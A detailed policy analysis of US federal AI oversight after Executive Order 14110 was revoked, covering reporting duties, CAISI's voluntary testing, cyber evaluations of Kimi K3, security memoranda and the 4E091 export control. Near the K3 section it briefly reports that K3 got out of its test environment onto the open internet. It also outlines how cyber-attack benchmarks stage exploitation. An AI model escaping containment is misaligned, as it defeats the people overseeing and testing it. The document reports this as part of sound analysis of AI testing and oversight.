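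Section 4.2(d) required the Secretary of Commerce to propose identity checks for resellers' foreign customers, whether or not those customers trained AI. Resellers would have had to record each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, as well as the IP addresses used to access the account and the times of access. The secretary could exempt a reseller that followed good security practices.

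This scheme was stricter than the one for US developers in that it could cut off a reseller's business, but it required much less information about the model. The government would have learned that a foreign company had trained a large model, but not what the model could do.

### Two executive orders in January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He did so through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda together. Its opening section gives reasons for the whole list, criticizing diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI.

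Executive Order 14148 also required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review all agency actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate", so the revocation did not automatically cancel those actions.

Three days later Trump signed an order specifically on AI, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set a policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance". The White House advisers for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security had to review all actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that might conflict with the new policy or obstruct it. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. If that took time, they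 had to grant any available exemptions in the meantime.

The order did not name the BIS survey or the proposed reporting rule. Both fell within the review, but the order left the advisers to decide whether either one was an obstacle to the policy.

### What lapsed and what remained

The revocation ended the federal definition of a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k), the interim thresholds and the instruction to collect reports. The quarterly reporting duty had never begun. The underlying legal power remained. Executive Order 14148 states that it does not impair authority that the law grants to an agency, and its list of revoked orders does not include Executive Order 13603, which had delegated the president's DPA powers to the Commerce Department.

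| Element | Where its legal force came from | Position after the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, thresholds and instruction to require reports | Executive Order 14110 | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Survey of January 2024 | DPA, section 705 | Subject to White House review; unclear whether BIS sought further answers |
| Quarterly reporting rule | None, because it was only a proposal | Never took effect; unclear whether BIS formally withdrew it |
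| Instruction to propose reports on foreign cloud customers | Executive Order 14110 | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Emergency powers over foreign use of US cloud services | Emergency powers act and Executive Orders 13694 and 13984 | Neither order is on the list of revocations |
| BIS's power to survey industry | DPA, section 705, and Executive Order 13603 | Not revoked, but subject to the DPA's expiry dates |

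It is uncertain whether the Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew the proposed rule. Its notice page (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) describes the rule as a proposal and mentions no withdrawal. This is weak evidence, because an agency can withdraw a rule through a separate Federal Register notice, or drop it from the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned rules, without changing the original page. Withdrawal would make little practical difference to developers, since a proposal isn't binding either way. An administration that wanted to revive the rule would have to rewrite it anyway, because the text cites Executive Order 14110 as part of its authority.

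If BIS had finished the rule in 2024, its definition and thresholds would have been in the Code of Federal Regulations, with the DPA itself as part of their legal basis. Revoking the executive order would probably not have removed them immediately. BIS would have had to suspend or repeal the regulation, and the definition might have outlasted the order by months.

It is also unclear whether BIS kept asking the surveyed companies for information. The revocation ended the order's requirement for continuing reports, but BIS could still have sent the same questions to the same companies under its general power to study defense suppliers.

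That power depends on Congress renewing the DPA, which it has recently done irregularly. Most of the act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it in November and extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Section 705, which grants the power to demand information, is not one of the four sections that never expire, so that power lapsed for several weeks. The annual defense act of December 2025 then extended the DPA to 30 September 2026, according to the briefing's 2026 update.

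A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion bill by 13 August.

Events since September suggest that Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act in some form. President Trump used it in October to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). In November, BIS and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 organizations on obstacles to 3D printing in the defense industry (Newsroom America). The oil decision is the better evidence, because BIS could run a voluntary survey even if section 705 had lapsed. The power to demand information from AI developers is therefore probably in force as of December 2026, although its next expiry date is unclear.

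If so, BIS could send developers a new mandatory survey without a new executive order or law. It could choose the recipients by their models' tested abilities instead of by training compute. The January 2025 revocation ended the instruction to use the power on AI companies and the definition that identified which companies to ask.

### The arguments over revocation

Executive Order 14179 justifies undoing Biden's AI policies by calling them "barriers to American AI innovation" and by saying that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

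The argument about ideology has little bearing on section 4.2, which dealt with weapons, software flaws, self-replication and the protection of model weights. It may apply better to other parts of Biden's wide-ranging order.

The argument about innovation is more relevant, since a company that has to report to the government has less time for other work. But the reports themselves would take little time. BIS estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the quarterly reports. It thought at most 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". If 15 had to report, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

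The burden on companies would have gone beyond the hours spent reporting. They would have given the government information that BIS itself called "extremely sensitive", and a leak could have helped competitors or hostile governments. More companies would also have had to report if BIS had left the threshold at 10^26 operations while training runs grew. Developers might reasonably have feared that a government collecting red-team results would eventually want to act on them, for example by delaying a release. Section 4.2(a) gave the government no power to do this, but the results reported under it would have provided evidence to justify such a power.

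Four months before the revocation, BIS had argued for keeping the duties. It wrote that the government needed "the most accurate, up-to-date information" for its decisions about the industry, including about any "potentially dangerous capabilities" that developers had found in their own models. Developers usually learn of such capabilities first and have commercial reasons not to disclose them. In his two January orders, Trump neither disputed this need nor explained how else the government would get the information.

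Trump's orders omitted a better argument for changing the scheme, which is that reports limited to training runs above 10^26 operations would have given officials an incomplete picture of which models were dangerous. The thresholds covered almost no models in use when BIS proposed its rule, and models trained with far less compute have since matched some of the largest. This argument supports changing which companies must report more than it supports ending the reports, because a developer's red-team results are among the few pieces of evidence about what a model can do that do not depend on its training compute.

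## Federal guidance and voluntary testing after the revocation

Federal agencies also wrote about dual-use foundation models in reports, guidance and national security policy that imposed no requirements on developers. President Trump's two orders of January 2025 named none of these documents, so the term remained in federal documents after the executive order that defined it was revoked. The government continued to test powerful models with their developers' consent, through an institute it has renamed twice.

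### The 2024 report on open weights

Biden's 2023 order asked for a report on dual-use foundation models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, published it on 30 July 2024. Open weights are hard to regulate because the developer can't recall them. But NTIA (2024) pointed out in its fact sheet that they also let small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals build on earlier work.

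*Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, a chapter of NTIA's report, compares three policies. The government could restrict the weights of dual-use foundation models, monitor the models while building the capacity to respond, or accept or promote openness. NTIA recommended monitoring, with no restrictions for the time being.

NTIA's main reason was a lack of evidence. It was interested in marginal risk, the harm that open weights make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or other tools. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA thought the models' marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" to quantify even with a perfect forecast of what the models could do. It conceded that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future open-weight models. It therefore wanted the government to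 improve its research methods and prepare policy responses for particular risk scenarios.

Under this approach, a model could meet every condition in section 3(k) and still not justify a restriction if its open weights added little to the existing danger. This is a sensible way to avoid restricting harmless releases, but NTIA's recommendation depends on officials finding a dangerous model before its weights are public, because nobody can reverse the release. The order's reporting duty was one way to get early evidence, and it ended less than six months after NTIA published its advice.

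The report did not need to be revoked, since advice to a president has no legal force. The Trump administration has also favored open weights, and in its July 2025 AI Action Plan it encouraged developers to publish them.

### NIST's unfinished guidance on misuse

The main federal guidance for developers was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025). The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.

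NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* recommends practices for developers and describes them as voluntary. Before training a model, a developer should work out how people might misuse it and plan how to manage that risk. The developer should protect the model's weights from theft, test for dangerous abilities, and release the model only with safeguards that match the risk. After release, the developer should watch for misuse and respond to it. The developer should also publish information about how it carries out these practices.

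According to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. The second draft has more advice for other companies in the AI supply chain, such as those that adapt or host a model someone else trained. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed that addition and the greater detail on when in a model's life a developer should take each step.

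AI 800-1 could have made the reporting duty more useful by advising companies on which red-team tests to run and how to run them. Officials would then have received more comparable results, at least from companies that chose to follow the guidance.

NIST accepted comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 until 15 March 2025, almost eight weeks after Trump revoked the order. It does not appear to have published a final version or reissued the guidance under another name. In a March 2026 update, Werner describes the draft as still active as of August 2025, but this is weak evidence that anyone was working on it. NIST has meanwhile published AI 800-4, a later document in the same series, on monitoring AI systems after deployment. So as of December 2026, AI 800-1 is best regarded as abandoned or dormant. The draft still uses the term "dual-use foundation model", and following its guidance is voluntary.

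### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a move away from regulation, but he left the institute's central role almost unchanged, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. In October 2024 Biden had made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing before and after a model's release.

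The testing became narrower. Biden had wanted it to address weapons and cyberattacks and, where appropriate, discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. CAISI focuses on national security and on how American models compare with foreign ones.

By October 2026 the government had renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This was part of a wider federal switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The new name did not create a class of "super intelligent" models with its own definition or duties. The center's agreements with developers and the evaluations it published before the change still carry the name CAISI.

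### Testing in the AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, acknowledges that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, including those from cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It recommends that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier systems, those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, for these risks. Other agencies with expertise in weapons and cyberattacks would help, and CAISI would work with them and with research institutions to keep the tests up to date.

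These risks closely match two of the three examples in the 2023 definition. The third, a model that evades human control, is not on the plan's list of national security risks, although the plan elsewhere supports research into controlling AI systems. So about six months after revoking Biden's order, the administration had adopted many of the same concerns about dangerous capabilities.

The plan does not define frontier systems as a category, and it sets no compute threshold or test score that would require an evaluation. CAISI and the developers decide together what to test. The plan is a statement of policy, so it guides how agencies use their existing powers but does not bind companies.

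The plan also directed CAISI to study whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes this instruction in a letter to Lutnick. Section 3(k) did not concern political content.

### What the testing agreements provide

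Anthropic and OpenAI signed the original testing agreements in August 2024, while Biden's order was in force. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

Under the 2024 agreements, NIST was to receive access to each company's "major new models" before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The May 2026 agreements raised the number of companies to five, but participation was still voluntary.

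According to NIST's announcement, a developer gives CAISI access to a model before release, often in a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's staff then test it, if necessary in a classified environment. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The developer can choose whether to use the results to improve the model. CAISI can test the model again after release. By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased.

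Under the agreements, government staff run tests themselves. In one respect this provides better evidence than the reporting duty, which gave officials only a company's own account of tests it had chosen.

The agreements have weaker coverage than the order did. Companies choose whether to sign, and no public definition determines which of their models are "major" or "frontier". The order applied to every developer above its threshold, willing or not. If a signatory withheld a dangerous model, no federal statute would require the company to submit it for testing, unless the government found another power to use.

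The Commerce Department removed its announcement of the agreements from its website within a week, Rozen reported for Reuters on 11 May. The text survives in a bulletin that NIST emailed to subscribers. Removing the page does not itself cancel the agreements. The department's reasons were still unclear in August 2026, when Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask why it had removed the announcement.

### What the published evaluations found

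CAISI's main published evaluations since the first renaming have been of Chinese models. It can test open-weight models without an agreement because it can download them.

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, on cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading US models. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI's index supports that estimate because it gives V4 Pro the same score as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

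Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested K3 together, focusing on cyberattack, and published their results on 23 July in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They used two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, was developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far the model gets in turning it into a working attack. It has 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The early stages include reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. In later stages, the model has to read and change the program's memory, take control of which instructions the program runs, and finally run arbitrary code, the most serious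 outcome.

"The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher than K3 |
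| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it access and told it to. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. It had no human defenders or defensive software, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through the network.

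K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it has the ability but is weak evidence of how reliably it can use it. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is better evidence of the gap between K3 and the leading models.

The testers also placed each model on an overall scale of cyber ability. Their method was inspired by item response theory, which is used in educational testing to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points higher would solve about 91% of them. K3's position is less certain than the others' because it depends on ExploitBench alone.

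For someone using the models as released, the practical difference between K3 and the US models could be smaller than the table suggests. The testers turned off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network.

A capability threshold would need tests of this kind, but these would not have settled whether K3 was a dual-use foundation model under the 2023 definition. The definition's cyber example involved both finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target, whereas ExploitBench gives the model the location of each flaw and covers only one program. The Last Ones is closer to that example because the model must get through a whole network, but someone would still have to decide whether one complete attack in ten attempts amounts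 to "high levels of performance". UK AISI and CAISI ranked K3 against other models but set no score above which a model is too dangerous, and neither had the power to delay the release of K3's weights.

The evaluation also did not cover evading human control, which the definition gives as an example. Khanna writes that in August, during another party's tests, K3 got out of its test environment and onto the open internet. A cyber score would not show whether a model is likely to do that.

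### Who controls the testing

Because CAISI has no fixed definition of the models it should test, the choice depends heavily on who runs it, and its leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

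The White House has meanwhile gained more control over the center. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press story saying the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. The center is formally still part of the Commerce Department.

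This could help the center coordinate with the security agencies, but it could also make it harder for the center to publish a finding that embarrasses the White House or a company the White House favors.

In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented Trump's new executive order on AI and cybersecurity, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reported pause, Senator Budd argued that the ability to evaluate frontier AI would only become more critical (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

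The pause was partial, since the K3 results came out the following month. But Khanna complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on propaganda and censorship, which the AI Action Plan had requested. By November the center had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

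There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed report could show attackers which model to use and for what. A general score like K3's would help them much less. Without such a score, outsiders cannot judge whether voluntary testing is finding dangerous models or whether anyone acts on the results.

### High-impact AI in M-25-21

The federal government has one clearly defined class of AI with duties attached. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, created it in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The class applies to federal agencies' own use of AI and does not depend on how powerful a model is.

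Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" if an agency uses its output as a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The label depends on the use, so the same model can be high-impact in one office and not in another. A simple statistical program that decides who receives disability payments would normally qualify, but even the most capable language model would not if officials used it only to summarize their meetings.

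The agency decides whether a use is high-impact, using the memorandum's list of purposes that it presumes are high-impact. If it is, the agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and make sure humans oversee it. People affected by a decision should have a way to appeal. Agencies can waive some of these requirements in particular cases, but must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

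A class based on use suits M-25-21 well because the danger is that an agency will make bad decisions about people, and a model's general ability tells you little about that risk. But this class can't replace the category of dual-use foundation models, because section 3(k) addressed risks from attackers outside federal agencies. M-25-21 binds agencies and affects developers only through their contracts with those agencies. It does not cover national security systems, which have separate rules.

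### The national security memoranda of 2024 and 2026

Those separate rules came from a memorandum that kept the term "dual-use foundation model" in presidential policy well after January 2025. Biden (2024) issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, also known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024, as the 2023 order had called for. It is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

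NSM-25 used two overlapping classes of model. It took its definition of dual-use foundation models from the 2023 order, and it defined frontier models as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance on public benchmarks or similar tests. A model loses its frontier status as better ones appear, but an old model that could help someone make a pathogen would still be a dual-use foundation model.

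Biden gave agencies specific tasks and deadlines for testing these models:

- The AI Safety Institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days. The tests would cover cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, harmful autonomous behavior, and the ability to automate the development of other models with the same abilities.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) was to develop rapid classified tests of how far a model could help with cyberattacks.
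- The Department of Energy was to complete an initial nuclear and radiological evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model, testing it both as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning.

Under NSM-25, if an agency determined that a dual-use foundation model could significantly harm public safety, the AI Safety Institute would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The developer did not have to follow the recommendations. The 2023 order had no such procedure.

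The memorandum also gave the institute 180 days to issue guidance on testing and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models. That deadline fell on 22 April 2025, about five weeks after comments closed on the second draft of AI 800-1, and the institute had not issued a final version by then.

NSM-25 remained in force after January 2025. Executive Order 14148 did not revoke it, but directed the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. The review under Executive Order 14179 also covered NSM-25, as an action taken under the 2023 order. Neither review appears to have ended it, because Trump later rescinded it on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance.

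A presidential memorandum that referred to dual-use foundation models remained in force for more than 16 months after the order defining them was revoked. Agencies could have kept interpreting the term by the old definition, but it is unclear whether any did, or how many of the memorandum's testing tasks they completed.

| Question | NSM-25, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What puts a model in a class? | Dangerous capabilities for dual-use foundation models, general performance for frontier models | No class in the public text |
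| Who decides? | The agencies that test models, without an official list | Agencies choose which AI to buy and test |
| What duty follows? | Agencies seek voluntary tests and tell developers about serious dangers | Agencies adopt advanced models quickly and make sure they are reliable and secure |
| What is its legal force in December 2026? | None, after its rescission on 5 June 2026 | Binds agencies, and affects companies through contracts |

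NSPM-11 is mainly about getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers. Trump told agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models" widely available to national security staff, but did not define the phrase. The memorandum defines eleven terms, including "AI security", "robustness" and "chain of command", but none is a class of models. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This recalls the 2023 order's concern about models evading control, but the memorandum treats controllability as a quality agencies should look for in a product and creates no special category for models that lack it.

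Testing under NSM-25 was meant to show whether a commercial model could help someone harm the public, whereas under NSPM-11 agencies mostly test whether the AI they use will work reliably and resist attack. The NSA and other security agencies must also offer willing companies partnerships, which can include joint red-teaming and help protecting their technology from theft. But NSPM-11 does not mention CAISI and is not addressed to the Commerce Department. CAISI's role in voluntary testing now comes from Lutnick's designation and other documents, such as the AI Action Plan.

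The strongest part of NSPM-11 for developers concerns government contracts. Agencies must make sure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or substantially alter an AI system that national security staff depend on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Losing a contract could cost a developer a great deal of money, but the penalty depends on the company's conduct as a supplier, so a developer with a very dangerous model and no government contracts would be unaffected.

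The public text may be incomplete, because Trump also ordered a classified annex by 3 September 2026. He gave agencies until early October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The annex could define a class of models by capability. Agencies would then have to apply that definition, but a developer without access to the annex could not check whether its model was covered.

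## Compute thresholds that stayed in export and investment rules

Two federal regulations still classify AI models by training compute. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, controls exports of model weights. It covers American frontier models, but the Commerce Department has announced that it will not enforce the rule. The Treasury Department's outbound investment rule, issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, restricts American investment in Chinese AI developers. It is in effect, but it does not cover models that American companies develop on their own. Both regulations remained after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 because neither relied on the order for its authority.

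### What classification 4E091 covers

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 never took effect. Most of the AI Diffusion Rule concerned AI chips, which would have needed a licence for export to any country. It also added an entry, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of goods, software and technology under export control.

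Classification 4E091 covers the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless an exemption applies. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the entry does not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code. BIS focused on weights because they take thousands of advanced chips and several months to produce, while the code is often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer.

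A model enters the class by its training compute, with no test of dangerous capability. In its 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Bureau of Industry and Security calls compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promises to consider better measures as they become available. The bureau set the threshold at 10^26 operations partly because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. It created the class because of the danger that more powerful models posed. Government experts expected the next generation of models, those above the threshold, to make weapons development and cyberattacks significantly easier.

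BIS settled some questions the 2023 order had left open about how to count training operations. It adopted the formula of six operations per parameter per training token and counted fine-tuning along with pre-training. Its rule for distillation applies if more than 10% of a model's training operations use unpublished data generated by a single other model. The developer must then add the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model's weights are also unpublished, the operations used to train that model.

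For example, suppose a company trains a closed model with 6 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on private data from a closed "teacher" model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to train. The countable total is:

6 × 10^25 + 7 × 10^25 = 1.3 × 10^26 operations, plus the compute used to generate the data

The new model falls under 4E091 even though its own training used little more than half the threshold. If the teacher's weights were public, the company would add only the compute for generating the data, and the model would probably stay below 10^26. If there were several closed teachers, the company would count the training of only the largest. A small distilled model can still fall outside the control if its teacher was also trained with well under 10^26 operations, but the total is harder to understate than it was under the 2023 order.

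### The exemption for published weights

Classification 4E091 does not apply to published weights, which the public can obtain without restrictions on redistribution. WilmerHale notes that an open-weight model's treatment therefore depends on its licence terms.

Under the exemption for open-weight models, a developer whose closed model is above the threshold would need a licence to send the weights to one data center in Brazil, but not to post them online for everyone. BIS defended the exemption by saying that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. Its examples of who benefits were small research groups studying model safety and small companies building translation tools. BIS cited NTIA's 2024 report and, like NTIA, proposed to keep monitoring the risks.

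Section 3(k)'s definition of a dual-use foundation model covered both open and closed models, but 4E091 exempts a model's weights once they are published, regardless of what the model can do.

Companies may also fine-tune a published model privately without bringing it under export controls, up to a limit of 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or 25% of a separate, adjustable threshold, whichever is higher. The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the operative text, which binds exporters, uses 2.5 × 10^25.

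### How the threshold follows the best open model

The adjustable threshold exists because BIS saw little point in guarding a closed model when anyone could download a better one. It releases closed models trained with fewer operations than someone would need to match the most advanced published model. The comparison assumes the most efficient published training methods and measures ability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which BIS did not name. In effect:

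threshold for closed models = 10^26 or the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever is higher

Better algorithms cannot lower the second figure. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence. If researchers later found a way to get the same performance with 10^26, the threshold would stay at 3 × 10^26, so a developer would not start needing a licence for a model it had already exported without one.

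This exclusion is the only part of 4E091 that depends on a model's tested ability, and it considers only the open model's ability. BIS's introduction describes the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the operative text compares their compute, which can give a different result. For example, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro roughly equals Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index with about a fiftieth of the training compute. If DeepSeek's published methods are good enough to reproduce its model, matching it takes far less than 10^26 operations, so the exclusion doesn't cover Grok 4. Its developer, xAI, would need a licence to export weights that are probably no more capable than ones already free to download. That would change only if there were an open model needing much more compute.

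An exporter can decide for itself whether a model qualifies for the exclusion, using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It can also ask BIS to classify the model. The current text still uses the institute's original name.

### What the licence requirement would do

The rule requires a licence to export 4E091 weights to any destination, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. BIS would presume approval for 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, and denial elsewhere.

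Under an exception, a company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners could hold the weights in most of the world without a licence if it took specified security measures. It could not hold them in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS said it applied strict rules because weights are easy to copy, and a terrorist group that obtained them could keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

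The rule also covers weights produced abroad if the developer trained the model on chips made with controlled US technology. BIS also warned cloud companies that if they help the US subsidiary of a business headquartered outside the partner countries train a 4E091 model, they should ask whether the customer plans to export the weights. If so, the cloud company should apply for a licence or tell the customer that one is needed.

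For an American developer, the licence requirement is stronger than the 2023 reporting duty because the government could refuse permission to move the weights abroad, a power it did not have under section 4.2. It is also narrower, because a company that kept its weights in the United States would not have to file anything, however dangerous the model. The company could still sell access to foreign customers through an app or a programming interface, because BIS placed no new restrictions on either. The rule does not require red-team tests or reports on what a model can do.

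### A rescission announced but not completed

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. The department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it would publish a regulation to formalize the rescission, followed by a replacement.

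Some commentators mistook the announcement for the rescission itself. An agency normally has to amend the Code of Federal Regulations to remove a rule, and Commerce had not done so. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a law-firm note from later that month, nevertheless says that BIS "rescinded" the rule. The mistake is understandable because the department's web page said it had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF version said it had "initiated" one.

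It is also unclear how much of the rule BIS intended to remove. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the control on model weights as part of the rule being rescinded. But in its spring 2025 Unified Agenda entry, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS wrote that it intended to rescind "portions" of the framework and did not specify which ones.

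A possible replacement, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", reached the White House budget office on 26 February 2026. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that Commerce withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, and that a US official said the text "was always a draft and remains a draft". Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. If so, the administration had considered a chip control with about the same geographic reach as the one it had renounced. Public accounts do not show whether the draft would have kept, changed or removed 4E091.

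### GAO's decision of May 2026

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether Commerce should have sent its announcement to Congress. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to submit each new rule to both houses and the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule.

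GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (B-337935, 12 May 2026) treats the planned rescission and the refusal to enforce as separate actions. The rescission was not yet final, because Commerce had not taken the necessary steps to change the regulation. The refusal to enforce was final, and it met the legal definition of a rule because it applied to every company the regulation covered, governed future conduct and changed the department's policy.

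In a letter of 30 January 2026, Commerce had objected that the press release only began a process and so was not a final action. It relied on a test from the federal appeals court in Washington, under which an action is final only if it completes an agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that the test determines when a private party can sue, not when Congress can review a rule. Commerce also could not point to any draft, comment period or other procedure for which the non-enforcement policy was a preliminary step.

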